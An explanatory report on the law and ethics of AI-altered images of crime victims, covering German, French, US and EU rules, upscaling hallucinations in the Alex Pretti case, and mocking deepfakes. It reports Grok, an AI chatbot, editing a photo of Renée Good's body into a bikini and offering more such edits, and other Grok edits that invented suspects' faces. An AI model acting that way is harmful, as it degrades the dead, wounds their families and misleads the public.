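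Under the German section, relatives can file the complaint, which they cannot do under the French offence. Prosecutors may also act on their own if they see a special public interest, so a victim without surviving relatives still has some protection. The section exempts acts that serve overriding legitimate interests, including art, scholarship and reporting on current or historical events. It forbids a picture of a body only if the display itself is grossly offensive.

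German families have civil remedies too. Under a 1907 statute, anyone who publishes a portrait of a dead person within ten years of the death needs the consent of close relatives. Pictures of contemporary history, which include much news photography, are exempt, but relatives can still object if publication would harm their legitimate interests.

German law sets no fixed end to the protection of a dead person's dignity. In the *Mephisto* case of 1971, the Federal Constitutional Court reviewed a ban on a novel by Klaus Mann whose main character closely resembled the dead actor Gustaf Gründgens. Gründgens's adopted son had won the ban. The judges agreed that the state must protect people's dignity after death, and that the need for protection fades as memory of the person fades. They split evenly on whether the ban went too far, so it stood. The case is relevant to invented images because the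 portrait in the novel was fictional.

### Laws on digital replicas

Most of the older rules assume that a real photograph exists. Newer laws deal with replicas, and in the United States they grew out of the right of publicity, which lets people control the commercial use of their name and likeness. Some states extend this right past death as a kind of property. Rosenberg notes in *Forgiveness Before Permission* that other states have no right of publicity, and suggests that new legislation may be the best way to deal with AI likenesses.

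California's post-mortem right of publicity used to cover only products, merchandise and advertising, as Right of Publicity Roadmap's *California Considers a Digital Replica Law for the Dead* explains. Under the California Legislature's *AB 1836* (2024), in force since January 2025, anyone who makes or distributes a digital replica of a "deceased personality" in a film, video or sound recording without the right holder's consent owes at least $10,000, according to Wolff's *California Expands Its Post-Mortem Right of Publicity Law*. Davis+Gilbert, a New York law firm, lists exceptions for fleeting uses, documentaries, news, criticism, satire and parody, but describes them as covering "certain" works, so not every satire qualifies.

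A "deceased personality" is someone whose likeness had commercial value at death or because of the death. A murder victim whose case became famous could qualify, but most victims' likenesses never gain commercial value. Relatives also have to register their claim with the state before they can collect damages, which few bereaved parents would think to do. The replica rule doesn't cover still pictures because it applies only to audiovisual works and sound recordings.

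Treating the likeness as property helps in murder cases because California law stops people from inheriting from someone they have feloniously and intentionally killed, so a husband convicted of murdering his wife could not inherit the right to her image. But heirs can sell the right, which the California Senate Judiciary Committee describes as freely transferable. A company with no connection to the dead person could then decide who may animate them.

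New York's version is narrower. Since May 2021, relatives have been able to sue over some replicas, but only those of a "deceased performer", according to the law firm MSK. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the civil rights law* defines this as a person who lived in New York at death and regularly acted, sang, danced or worked in another listed occupation for a living. The amendment, which took effect on 11 December 2025, requires prior consent for replicas in films, recordings and live musical performances, according to Martens in *Fashion and entertainment professionals take note*. A separate part of the statute forbids using dead people's images for commercial purposes without the consent of their heirs or executors, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York State of Mind* (2026). Offenders may owe punitive damages on top of compensation, according to Debevoise's *New York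 Enacts Landmark AI & Right of Publicity Laws* (2025). The performers' rule doesn't protect a shop worker killed in Queens, and the commercial-use rule doesn't apply to a stranger who posts a cruel fake for fun.

In 2025, Denmark's government proposed an amendment to the Copyright Act that would forbid publishing realistic digital imitations of a person's face, body or voice without consent, whether or not the person was known to the public. The draft set a start date of 31 March 2026. Anyone who wants to rely on it should first check whether parliament enacted it, and in what form.

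The proposed NO FAKES Act would create a similar right across the United States. Senators from both parties introduced the current version in April 2025, and it will lapse in early January 2027 unless Congress passes it first. Its definition of a replica includes still images and real pictures whose fundamental character has been changed. Services that host users' posts would have to take down unauthorised replicas after a complaint.

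| Law | Who holds the right | How long after death | Are ordinary people covered? | Main exceptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California | Whoever inherited or bought it | 70 years | Only if the likeness had commercial value at death or because of it | News, documentary, criticism, satire, parody, fleeting use |
| New York, replicas | Heirs of a performer | 40 years | No | News, comment, satire, parody |
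| Denmark, 2025 draft | The person, then survivors | 50 years | Yes | Satire, parody, social criticism |
| NO FAKES Act, 2025 bill | Heirs or whoever they pass it to | 10 years, renewable while the likeness is in public use, up to 70 | Yes | News, documentary, criticism, satire, parody |
| EU AI Act, Article 50 | Nobody; it imposes a duty to label | No limit | Yes | Personal use; lighter duty for art and satire |

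Private victims have the least protection under the two American statutes already in force. The NO FAKES bill would protect them for ten years, but after that a family could renew the right only by showing that it had used the dead person's likeness in public. A performer's estate does that routinely, but parents who had kept their son's face private would lose the right.

### The European duty to label

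Article 50 of the EU AI Act, which has applied since 2 August 2026, requires people to disclose that a picture is artificial, but it gives the dead and their relatives no right to forbid one. Providers must put machine-readable marks in the images their systems generate or alter, though those with systems already on the market got a few extra months to comply. Companies, newsrooms and others who use AI in their work must tell viewers when a picture is a deepfake. The act defines a deepfake as AI-made or AI-altered content that resembles existing persons, objects, places or events and would falsely appear authentic.

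It is unclear whether a dead person counts as an "existing" person. This will often not matter, because an edited photograph of a killing also resembles a real place and a real event. In evidently artistic or satirical work, a notice that doesn't spoil the work is enough. Providers need not mark the output of tools that only assist with standard editing or leave the input substantially unchanged. Fines for breaches can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher for a large company.

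The private-use exemption matters most for pictures of victims. People who use AI for a personal, non-professional purpose have no duty to label anything. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation does not protect dead victims either, because it covers only living people.

### One altered photo in three places

Suppose a robber shoots and kills a shop worker in the street, and a news agency photographs his body. A stranger uploads the photo to an image-editing model, gives the dead man a grin and a party hat, and posts the result without a label. The man was not famous, and his parents want the picture gone.

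In California the parents cannot sue for defamation, and the replica statute does not cover the picture because it is a still and their son's likeness had no commercial value. They could try the privacy claim from *Catsouras*, but the stranger would reply that the photograph was already in the news and that the grin is not a private fact. A claim for emotional distress is promising if the stranger sent them the picture or tagged them in it, but weak if the stranger shared it only with his or her own followers. If the post also comments on crime or policing, the stranger can invoke *Snyder v. Phelps*. Federal law also protects the platform from most lawsuits over what users post.

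In California, the photographer's news agency may be best placed to act. It normally owns the copyright in the original photo, and an edited version copies much of it, so the agency can demand that the platform take the edit down. The stranger could answer that the edit is a parody, which American copyright law sometimes permits. The parents have no say in the copyright claim unless the agency chooses to help.

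French law gives the parents a much stronger position. They can ask a civil judge for an urgent order, relying on their own private life and on the respect due to their son. In the Halimi case, the French judges accepted that relatives may oppose the reproduction of a dead person's image when it harms his memory. The public's interest in the shooting would protect the agency's original better than the version with the party hat, because the hat adds no information about the crime. The dignity offence would not help, because only the son could have complained. Since 2024 France has also punished publishing an AI-made likeness of a person without consent if it is neither obvious nor stated that the likeness is AI-made, but it is doubtful that this covers the dead.

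In Germany the parents can complain to the police as well as sue. Adding a grin and a party hat to a photograph of a man's corpse lying in the street very likely makes it a grossly offensive display, even if the original photograph was not one. The stranger's lawyer would probably argue that section 201a covers camera images and not generated ones. That argument is weaker here than it would be for an image generated from text alone, because this image began as a photograph of a real body. The stranger could also claim that the image is art or satire, but would then have to explain its point.

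In both European countries, the parents can also report the picture to the platform under the EU's Digital Services Act. A platform that ignores a well-founded notice of illegal content can become liable for that content, so it has a reason to act even if nobody can identify the stranger. The labelling duty does not apply to the stranger, who was acting for private amusement. The provider's invisible mark should still be in the file unless the platform has stripped it out, and it could help the parents show that the picture is fake.

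## Why does enhancing or restoring a victim's photo mislead?

Many people who alter a victim's photo mean well. They want to make out what happened in a blurred video, or to give a dead man a better portrait than the one his employer took. But viewers easily mistake an enhanced photo for a clearer copy of the original, which they wouldn't do with an obvious edit such as an added party hat.

### Detail that the camera never recorded

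Suppose a phone camera stores one grey value for a patch of the scene where a better camera would have stored four. That value is roughly the average of the four, say 120 on the usual scale from 0 (black) to 255 (white). About 11 million different sets of four values have that average. When a user asks for a picture twice as wide and twice as high, the model has to pick a set of four values for every pixel. Neighbouring pixels and general knowledge of what hands and pavements look like rule out most combinations, but many natural-looking pictures remain. The dark shape in a man's hand may be a phone in some of them and a gun in others.

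One way to handle this is to average all the sharp pictures that could lie behind the blurred one, giving likelier pictures more weight. That keeps the expected error as small as possible, but an average of many sharp pictures is itself blurred. Another way is to pick a single sharp picture, giving likelier ones a better chance. The result looks like a photograph but is less accurate. Let *x* be the true sharp picture, *m* the average and *p* the picked one. Given the blurred photo, *x* and *p* are independent draws from the same set of possibilities, so they lie equally far from *m* on average, and their squared distances add up:

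E|*x* − *p*|² = E|*x* − *m*|² + E|*p* − *m*|² = 2 E|*x* − *m*|²

Here E is the expected value. By this measure, the realistic-looking picture has twice the error of the blurred one. In 2018 the engineers Yochai Blau and Tomer Michaeli proved that, past a certain point, no method can make restored pictures look more natural without making them less accurate.

Image-editing models behave roughly like the program that picks one possible sharp image, and nothing forces that image to agree with the blurred original. *HalluGen* (2025), a study of image restoration, calls the results "plausible but incorrect structures". Engineers also have trouble scoring such errors. *Hallucination Score* (2025) points out that a measure based on the model's uncertainty does not separate realistic mistakes that people would judge very differently. For example, people would probably ignore an invented brick in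 the wall behind a victim, but an invented weapon could determine what they believe about the killing.

Some detail is recorded but hard to see, and brightening a dark frame can reveal it. Software can also recover detail by combining several frames of a video, since each samples the scene slightly differently. Footage from another angle can add far more.

### The sharpened frame of Alex Pretti's killing

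On 24 January 2026, federal immigration agents shot and killed Alex Pretti, a 37-year-old intensive care nurse, on a street in Minneapolis. The Department of Homeland Security said he had approached officers with a handgun and that they had fired in self-defence. Briceño (2026) reports in *Social media users spread AI-manipulated image of Alex Pretti holding gun* that several videos showed Pretti holding a phone, and that authenticated footage showed an agent taking Pretti's gun from its holster.

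A dark, very blurred frame one minute and three seconds into one of the videos shows Pretti on the ground among the agents. Somebody ran it through an AI tool, and by 25 January a crisp version was spreading on social media. *AI-Altered Image Of Immigration Officers' Scuffle With Alex Pretti*, Thompson's article for the fact-checking site Lead Stories, overlays the two pictures. In the AI version, the agent kneeling beside Pretti has no head and no hands. Another agent's hand, detailed enough to show a wedding band, rests where the head should be. A boot looks something like a lump of ice.

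Briceño uploaded the picture to Google's Gemini, which detected SynthID, the invisible watermark that Google's tools add to images they create or edit. Oren Etzioni, who founded a group that detects manipulated media, pointed out other errors to her, including a rifle partly sunk into the ground and asphalt that did not match the dirt and snow on the real road. According to the fact-checking network CEDMO, Hany Farid, a digital forensics specialist at the University of California, Berkeley, told the news agency AFP that his company's lab had also concluded that the picture was an AI enhancement of a real frame.

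Careful viewers could tell from the missing head that something was wrong with the picture, but many people looked at Pretti's right hand. The object in it was still indistinct, and some users took it for a gun. Raymond Thomas, a retired general, posted the picture in reply to Stephen Miller, a senior White House aide who had called Pretti "a would-be assassin". People who condemned the shooting also shared it. The Minnesota Star Tribune's *AI image of Alex Pretti's killing is the latest altered photo* (2026) reproduced a copy from the X account of Fred Guttenberg, the Parkland father who had found *The Washington Post*'s shooting photos unnecessary.

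On 28 January Dick Durbin of Illinois, the second-ranking Democrat in the US Senate, displayed the AI version during a speech against funding the Department of Homeland Security. According to the Congressional Record (2026), he pointed out the camera in Pretti's right hand and the absence of any obvious gun, and concluded, "The photo tells the story." Shortly afterwards he accused the Trump administration of telling Americans not to believe their eyes.

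Durbin was right about the hand, since the genuine videos show a phone in it. His staff could have made the same point with those videos, or even with the blurred frame. By showing an invented picture, he gave his opponents a reason to dismiss a true claim. After he posted the speech on X, users demanded an apology. The edit had removed a man's head, but on 30 January his office said that staff had not realised the widely shared image "had been slightly edited" and regretted the mistake.

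The episode changed what the coverage was about, though it is hard to say how much it hurt Durbin, who was not running for re-election. AFP's report, published in The Peninsula as *'Misrepresent reality': AI-altered shooting image surfaces in US Senate* (2026), was mostly about the picture and hardly covered the funding he wanted to block. The Western Journal, a conservative outlet, mocked him in *Dem. Legend Dick Durbin Used Giant AI Deep Fake Photo* for having championed legislation against deepfakes.

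Farid told The Minnesota Star Tribune that no court would admit the picture as evidence, and that it was harder to argue about than an outright invention because it mixed real and hallucinated elements. Someone who calls it fake can seem to be siding with the agents, even if they only mean that AI altered it. Full Fact's *AI-enhanced image of Minneapolis shooting shared online* (2026) reports that the former Sky News presenter Kay Burley called it a "deeply troubling image" on X, then replied to a user who identified it as AI-generated that there was a difference between a photo and an image. Probably few of the thousands of people who shared the picture drew that distinction.

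Duke (2026), in *Video Of Alex Pretti's Gun Misfiring In ICE Agent's Hand*, examined a video, also described as AI-enhanced, in which the gun taken from Pretti goes off in an agent's hand. The muzzle flash, smoke and sparks from the pavement were not in the original footage. A similar clip on Facebook had more than 44 million views by the end of January. Investigators had not yet established whether the gun had fired, so the video supplied invented evidence on a question whose answer could have affected who was to blame for the shooting.

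### A more flattering portrait

On 26 January the American news channel MS NOW showed a portrait of Pretti in his nurse's scrubs on its programme *Deadline: White House*. It was based on his official Department of Veterans Affairs portrait, which was available only as a poor photo of a photo. According to PetaPixel's *This AI-Enhanced Photo of Alex Pretti Was Aired by Major News Outlets*, somebody had put it through an AI model to make it clearer. The new version had broader shoulders, more tanned skin and a less pronounced nose, and the lettering embroidered on his shirt had become gibberish.

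Ilyosbekov found the same beautification in edits where no one had requested it, so the person who made the picture may have asked only for better quality.

MS NOW told Snopes, a fact-checking site, that it had used the image without knowing it was altered. The *Daily Mail* and *International Business Times* ran it too. Fox News reported that the podcaster Joe Rogan nevertheless accused the channel of making Pretti handsome "so people would be more sympathetic to him getting shot". MS NOW re-edited the segment on YouTube and added a note admitting it had used an AI-enhanced image.

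The press ban on manipulating photos did not prevent this, because MS NOW's staff had not manipulated anything. Their mistake was taking a picture from the internet without establishing where it came from. They could have avoided the problem by using a photograph from Pretti's father that the AP was distributing. The flattering version also gave people who disliked the coverage a reason to suspect the channel of bias, even though Pretti's appearance had no bearing on whether the shooting was justified.

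### A masked agent and a blurred suspect

On 7 January, less than three weeks before Pretti's death, an immigration agent shot and killed Renée Good in Minneapolis. Eyewitness videos showed the agent wearing a mask. X users asked Grok, the platform's built-in chatbot, to "unmask" him, and it returned a picture of a man without a mask.

A blurred face still limits what the person could look like, but a mask hides the nose, mouth and jaw completely, so Grok had little more than the eyes and the shape of the head to work from. Farid told NPR that AI enhancement tends to hallucinate facial details and can produce a clear picture that is useless for identifying anyone.

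The name Steve Grove began to circulate with the invented face, and people targeted at least two men with that name. One, a gun shop owner in Springfield, Missouri, had his Facebook page attacked. He told a local newspaper that he didn't look like the man in the picture, as he had 20 inches of hair. The other was the publisher of The Minnesota Star Tribune, which suspected a coordinated disinformation campaign. NPR's *AI images and internet rumors spread confusion about ICE agent* (2026) could not establish where the name had come from, so the picture may not have led anybody to it. But a face makes a rumour look like an identification. Reporters later named the agent as Jonathan Ross, whose face did not match the picture.

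The same thing had happened after the killing of the conservative activist Charlie Kirk at a Utah university on 10 September 2025. The next day the FBI released security-camera images of a "person of interest" in a stairwell, and X users asked Grok to sharpen them. Grok drew a different person, changed the sunglasses, and replaced the flag design on the shirt with a white patch of random shapes. When a user asked for better quality, Grok produced a man who looked like Nicolás Maduro, then president of Venezuela.

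A sheriff's office in Utah shared one of the Grok pictures, with the watermark still on it, as a "much clearer image of the suspect" than others in the media. It later edited the post to say that the photo appeared to be AI-enhanced. On 12 September the authorities published a mugshot of Tyler Robinson, the man they had arrested. PolitiFact's *Image altered by AI led to false claims about shooter* describes how people on TikTok and X compared the mugshot with the altered pictures, noticed that the nose, mouth and chin were different, and concluded that the police had the wrong man.

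They were right that the faces differed, but they mistook Grok's picture for the FBI's. An enhanced image of a suspect can therefore direct suspicion at somebody who resembles the invented face, or cast doubt on the arrest of somebody who doesn't. In a murder case, either could make it harder for the victim's family to see the right person convicted.

### Tributes with the wrong faces

On 22 August 2026 a car travelling the wrong way along the A66 near Middlesbrough, in north-east England, hit a police car and killed two officers, PC Tom Clough, 38, and PC Matthew Blades, 37. Strangers posted tributes on social media with portraits that showed neither man, according to Full Fact's *Fake portraits of police officers killed in crash shared online* (2026). Cleveland Police confirmed that the portraits were AI-generated, and the tribute graphic carried an invisible watermark from OpenAI's tools.

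The officers died in a crash, not an attack, but the same error could follow any death in the news. People want to mourn a named person within hours, and a model can generate a face before the family has released a photo. Whoever made the portraits may have wanted to honour the men. But anyone who shared them was asking friends to remember two faces that belonged to nobody, while relatives saw strangers in place of a husband or a son. Searching the picture for errors would not have helped much, because a realistic portrait of an invented policeman has no original to compare it with. The reliable check was to look for the photographs that Cleveland Police released.

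### Smiles on the faces of Khmer Rouge prisoners

Generative AI has made such changes easy, but a skilled retoucher could already do serious harm. Between 1975 and 1979, the Khmer Rouge killed between 1.5 and 2 million people in Cambodia. At the S-21 prison in Phnom Penh, guards photographed thousands of prisoners on arrival, before torturing and executing them. The prison is now the Tuol Sleng Genocide Museum, which holds the portraits.

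On 9 April 2021 the news website VICE published an interview with Matt Loughrey, an Irish artist who restores and colours old photographs, illustrated with his versions of the S-21 portraits. In some of them he had also added smiles to the prisoners' faces. According to HKFP, a Hong Kong news site, Loughrey told VICE that women in particular had been smiling, perhaps from nervousness or to be friendly with their captors. The article did not make clear that some of the smiles had been added digitally, so readers got a psychological explanation for expressions that did not appear in some of the original photographs.

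Cambodia's Ministry of Culture and Fine Arts threatened legal action on 11 April, and VICE took the article down within hours. The ministry objected that the pictures harmed the victims' dignity, distorted the country's history and violated the museum's rights as owner of the photographs. It also cited Cambodia's 2005 law on archives. *A Story about an Irish Artist's Putting Smiles on Photos* (Sao and Nhek, 2021) reports that Hang Nisay, the museum's director, said Loughrey had apparently taken the portraits from the museum's website without asking. The museum had launched the site that January to help families find their relatives, and families would need unaltered portraits to recognize them.

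One Twitter user recognised her uncle in a picture and said that Loughrey had never contacted the family and that his story about her uncle was probably untrue. The National Cambodian Heritage and Killing Fields Museum also protested that nobody had asked the families. Loughrey reportedly replied that some Cambodian families had requested the smiles and that feedback had been positive. Even if that was true, it did not address the complaint of the woman whose uncle's picture he had used.

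The smiles also falsified the evidence. Chea Sopheap, who directs an audiovisual archive in Phnom Penh, said he had never seen a smiling S-21 portrait at the museum, and argued that a smile implies the prisoner was happy. The frightened faces are part of the record of what the regime did. The University of Washington's *SEAC-AES Statement about manipulated S-21 images* (2021) quotes Rithy Panh, a Cambodian film-maker who has made documentaries about S-21: "Years later, the forger asks him to smile." The statement also rejects the claim that colour and smiles "humanized" the prisoners, because it implies that outsiders are the ones with the power to make Cambodians human.

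### Can an edited picture change what people remember?

The false smiles do more harm if they change how people remember the original photo, and an experiment suggests that edits can do this. In *Synthetic Human Memories*, Pataranutaporn, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues (2024) showed 200 Americans 24 ordinary photographs, including wedding pictures and news scenes, for two minutes. The participants then played Pac-Man for two minutes before the researchers divided them at random into four groups of 50 and showed each group a second set of pictures.

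One group saw the same photographs again, and another saw a set in which AI had changed 12 of the 24, for example by altering a woman's expression or adding a military vehicle. A third group saw five-second AI videos made from the original photographs, and a fourth saw videos made from the edited ones. Everyone then answered questions about the *original* photographs, such as whether the bride had been smiling, and rated their confidence from 1 to 7. The researchers counted each wrong answer about the 12 test pictures as a false memory.

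| What the group saw second | False memories out of 12 | Confidence in them |
|---|---|---|
| The original photographs | 2.3 (19%) | 4.5 |
| Videos made from the originals | 2.8 (24%) | 4.4 |
| AI-edited photographs | 3.8 (31%) | 5.0 |
| Videos made from the edited photographs | 4.6 (39%) | 5.4 |

People who saw edited photographs had 1.67 times as many false memories as those who saw the originals again, and people who saw videos of the edited photographs had 2.05 times as many. They were also more confident in their mistakes. Errors were most common when the edits changed people. Participants who saw the edited photographs got 42% of the questions about those edits wrong, compared with 19% for those who saw the originals twice.

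Errors rose even though every group saw the label "AI-enhanced image". Without an unlabeled group for comparison, the experiment can't show whether the label helped a little. The label also didn't tell participants what had changed, and the word "enhanced" may have suggested better quality more than altered content, much as it did in the posts about Pretti.

The effect the researchers call "false memory" is fairly modest. Participants saw strangers' photographs for about five seconds each and answered questions minutes later, so some may simply have confused the two sets. The experiment gives little evidence about whether a bereaved mother would forget her son's real face. Its participants were more like a stranger who scrolls past a blurred video of a shooting and then a sharpened frame from it, and who might later sit on the jury.

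Earlier research on public events found a similar effect. In 2007 Dario Sacchi, Franca Agnoli and Elizabeth Loftus, who also worked on the AI experiment, showed people a photograph of a peaceful protest in Rome that had been doctored to add signs of confrontation. Those people remembered the protest as more violent than people who saw the original did. Implanting a memory of an entire event seems much harder. In Loftus's best-known study, some adults came to believe they had been lost in a shopping mall as children, and a 2023 replication reported the effect in 35% of participants. But a reanalysis described in Neuroscience News' *False Memories Are Harder to Create Than Once Thought* found that none of the replication's participants had formed a fully false memory.

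Nobody outside the team appears to have repeated the experiment with AI-edited pictures. Until somebody does, preferably with news footage and a delay of weeks, the direction of the effect deserves more weight than the exact ratios.

### The case for restoring and colouring

The best argument for restoration is that an old print is already an imperfect record. Black-and-white film didn't record the colours, and the scratches came later. A retoucher who fills a crack in a patch of sky brings the picture closer to what the lens captured, and a grey photo of a murdered girl doesn't show her as she looked. Some families have only one photograph of a dead relative, and it may be torn. They may prefer to hang a repaired version even though they know it is partly a guess.

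People who edit their own photos seem to set sensible limits. In *I'm happy even though it's not real* (Wu, van den Hoven and colleagues, 2026), 12 people in Australia used an image-editing model on personal photos that were about one, five and ten years old. They cared more about matching how a moment had felt than about accuracy. They readily changed backgrounds but mostly treated faces as off limits, because they felt a changed face was no longer the person. The study was small and the participants were not editing photos of people who had died violently, but Loughrey and the makers of Pretti's portrait both changed faces, which these participants mostly avoided.

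With current tools, it is hard to repair a photo without also changing the person's face. Wu and colleagues cite a practitioner analysis that found even minimal AI restoration can make faces more alike and subtly alter the record. A user who wants only the scratches removed may get back a face that differs slightly from the victim's.

Archives accept restoration under conditions that address this. The code of ethics of the International Federation of Film Archives, which was written for film but suits photographs, lets restorers fill in missing parts and remove the effects of wear, but not distort the nature of the original. Restorers must record debatable decisions and share that record with researchers and audiences. Archivists keep the original, so anyone can check the restoration against it. An archivist who uses an image-editing model could meet these conditions by pasting only the repaired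 patch back over the scan. A tear across the mouth would still be a problem, because the patch would contain an invented expression.

Colouring is more contentious, because every colour is a guess unless a uniform or surviving garment shows what it was. Luke McKernan, then a curator of moving images at the British Library, has argued that colour widens the distance from the past by replacing a real document with a modern one. But some institutions accept colouring even for victims of genocide. In 2018 the Brazilian artist Marina Amaral, working with the Auschwitz museum, coloured the camp's registration photographs of Czesława Kwoka, a 14-year-old Polish girl whom the Nazis murdered there. Amaral did not change her expression. The photographer had recalled that a guard beat the girl just before he took the pictures, and the blood on her cut lip is easier to see in colour.

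Loughrey was also colouring prison portraits of people who were about to die. He worked without the museum's permission, changed the faces, and let VICE's readers believe that the prisoners had smiled. If a family did ask him for a smile, he could have made them a private print, and they would have known that he had added it.

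## What happens when edited pictures mock or deny a victim's suffering?

People who sharpen a blurred frame of a shooting usually want to know what happened. Others edit victims' photos to humiliate the victims or to persuade the public that nobody hurt them, and some invent victims to attract clicks. The large social media platforms prohibit most of these pictures, but some of their rules apply only if the person depicted complains, and that person may be dead.

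### The pictures of Renée Good

Within hours of an agent fatally shooting Renée Good on 7 January 2026, some X users had Grok edit photos of her to put her in a bikini. They used an old photo of her smiling and a new one of her body slumped over in her car (McCarthy and Chopra, 2026, *After Minneapolis shooting, AI fabrications of victim and shooter*, AFP).

The photo of Good's body appeared to show her covered in her own blood. According to Mother Jones' *Grok Deepfaked Renée Nicole Good's Body Into a Bikini* (2026), the user who had asked for the edit was delighted, and Grok offered to fix other "wardrobe malfunctions". In other posts, Grok called the edit an unintentional use of sensitive content and said the picture might violate the Take It Down Act, a 2025 US law against publishing intimate images without consent. Chatbots generate such text in response to whatever users ask, so these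 posts may not be a real admission, though they read like one. When AFP asked xAI, the company behind Grok, for comment, it received the automatic reply "Legacy Media Lies."

A filter for graphic images could have stopped only the edit of Good's body, but a ban on undressing real people without their consent would have stopped both edits. Grok would not have had to identify her or determine whether she was alive.

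Indicator's *Grok's mass undressing event isn't an aberration. It's the new normal* reports that Grok accepted a request to add a swastika bikini to a photo of a Holocaust survivor. Grok was already undressing living people in large numbers. In one ten-minute period, Reuters counted 102 requests to put people in bikinis, and Grok fully complied with at least 21. On 9 January X restricted some of Grok's image features to paying users, and xAI later made further changes.

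The Take It Down Act did little to help Good's family. Its requirement that platforms remove such images within 48 hours of a report took effect only in May 2026. Indicator, a publication that investigates online deception, also doubted that the act covered bikini pictures.

Users also mistook another woman for the victim and used AI to undress her in a picture too. One AI image turned her into a fountain, with water pouring from a hole in her neck. Another showed her lying on a road under a masked agent's knee, like George Floyd. Degrading a victim minutes after a killing also endangers living people, because users often don't yet know who the victim is.

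### Videos that make the dead tell the joke

A week after the shooting, *'Digital desecrations'* (Mantzarlis, 2026) described more than 20 AI videos of Good on Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube. In one she sits at the wheel, smiles at the camera and starts singing "Ice Ice Baby", a pun on ICE, the agency whose officer killed her. In another she says that her pronouns are "was/were" and that she brought her death on herself. Mantzarlis also found dozens of deepfakes of other people who had died tragically, including Charlie Kirk and the basketball player Kobe Bryant, who died in a helicopter crash.

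Before publishing, Mantzarlis sent examples to the platforms. TikTok deleted 41 of 102 videos and added AI labels to some of the rest. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, said it would review the four it received. YouTube decided that none of its three broke the rules but labelled one as AI. We can't rank the platforms from these numbers, because the samples differed greatly in size and weren't random. A journalist about to publish also gets more attention than an ordinary user, which makes TikTok's 40% removal rate less impressive, unless many of the other 61 videos were harmless.

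Labeling the video doesn't make it less insulting. A label can correct a false belief about how someone made the video, but few viewers can have thought that Good recorded a joke about her own death.

Several scholars told Mantzarlis that people have mocked the dead for centuries. The information scholar Tonia Sutherland has documented how white Americans mailed each other pictures of lynchings. From 1996 to 2012, the website Rotten.com displayed photos of corpses. Tamara Kneese, who wrote a book about death online, said that trolls had long harassed the families of well-known murder victims. This history suggests that a rule for image models will not end the cruelty.

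Julie Carpenter, who studies how people relate to machines, replied that AI changes the kind of mockery. A cartoon depicts the dead person, but a synthetic video uses the person's face and voice to say new words, which she said "borrows the authority of the person's likeness". The scripts about Good fit this description, because the video had her accept the blame for her death while the public was still arguing over whether she was at fault.

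Carpenter's argument has limits. Speaking for the dead isn't entirely new, since a stranger taunted Nicole Catsouras's father with a message written as if his daughter were alive. The argument also doesn't apply to a still picture of a body in a bikini, where nobody speaks. And a viewer who knows that a video is a cruel joke is unlikely to take it as the victim's testimony. Borrowing the victim's authority matters most when the words are plausible and the tone is serious, as in an invented confession or a tearful account of the crime.

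People mocked victims in pictures long before image models existed, but that is no reason for a provider to help them do it. A lynching postcard needed a photographer and a printer, and either could have refused the work. The provider of an image model is in much the same position as the printer, except that it fills each order in seconds without anyone looking at it.

### The wounded man and the make-up artist

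On 14 December 2025 two gunmen, a father and son, killed 15 people at a Hanukkah event near Bondi Beach in Sydney. A bullet grazed the head of Arsen Ostrovsky, an Israeli lawyer who had recently moved to Australia. He gave television interviews at the scene in a bandage and a bloodstained T-shirt, and a friend posted a selfie Ostrovsky had taken with blood on his face.

By the next night, people were sharing a picture of a smiling man who resembled Ostrovsky, sitting on the ground while a make-up artist applied fake blood and a film crew looked on. Posts presented it as proof that he was a "crisis actor" and that the government had staged the attack. The picture collected more than 41,000 likes on X, according to Full Fact's *Fake AI image of Bondi Beach victim having blood applied circulates online* (2025).

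There is strong evidence that the picture was made with AI. It carried Google's SynthID watermark. Driver (2025), in *AI image pushes Bondi Beach attack conspiracy*, compared it with the television footage and found that the lettering on the T-shirt was illegible, the bloodstains were in different places and two cars in the background had merged. Taouk, Workman and Hair (2025), in *Racist and antisemitic false information spreads online following Bondi Beach terrorism attack*, reported that Ostrovsky wore shorts that day, while the man in the picture wore trousers. Full Fact thought somebody had probably used the genuine pictures of him as a prompt.

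People who checked the picture with other tools got the wrong answer. An article on Pravda, a Russian disinformation site, included a screenshot of an AI detector that rated the picture "100 per cent human". Gizmodo's *AI image falsely suggests Bondi Beach terror attack was staged* reports that Grok, ChatGPT and Claude all classified it as real. Google's check gave the right answer because the picture came from a Google tool and still carried its watermark. If the forger had used an open model without a watermark, fact-checkers would have had only the T-shirt and the cars as evidence.

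A second fake, edited from a real photograph, appeared within days. On 16 December the Israeli embassy posted a photo of Ostrovsky sitting in his hospital bed, with a bandage on his head and the ambassador beside him. In the edited version the bandage was gone and his skin was unmarked. A post on X claimed he hadn't known he was being photographed, and it drew nearly a million views. When fact-checkers at the Australian news agency AAP asked Google's Gemini to remove the bandage from the original, the result was strikingly similar to the fake (Elmas, 2025, *Wounded Bondi survivor again being targeted with AI-generated images*).

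The request to remove the bandage is harder for a provider to judge than a request to undress a corpse, because the words contain no insult and the photo is not graphic. Ostrovsky's wife might have typed the same sentence to see him well again. The edit became a lie when somebody published it with a caption, and the provider never sees the caption. A rule that refused every such edit would turn away many patients and relatives. A watermark lets the edit go ahead and helps fact-checkers expose it afterwards, though the correction arrives later than the fake and doesn't reach everyone who saw it.

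Ostrovsky saw the pictures as hospital staff prepared him for surgery. In June 2026 he testified before Australia's royal commission on antisemitism, a public inquiry set up after the attack. According to Ynet's *'Covered in ketchup': Sydney terror attack survivor targeted by antisemitic deepfakes*, he described another fake that showed him covered in blood and holding an Oscar, and said the campaign was trying to "completely erase my experience". Denial harms victims further because they have to prove they were hurt.

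After he complained, Meta removed manipulated images of him from Facebook and Instagram, while X and YouTube only confirmed receiving his reports, according to Jackson and Stephenson in *Elon Musk's X slammed by Bondi commission for 'double standards'*.

YouTube's representative then had to defend a related video at the commission, in which four men speculate that Ostrovsky is an intelligence asset with a theatre degree who faked the blood. YouTube's harassment policy forbids content that denies or minimises "someone's role as a victim" of a well-documented major violent event. Rachel Lord, a senior manager at the company, testified that senior reviewers had nevertheless cleared the video. She said they were looking for denial that the attack took place or that people died in it, according to de Silva in *'Really serious': YouTube slammed over Bondi video*. On that reading, the policy lets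 people call a survivor an actor as long as they accept that others died.

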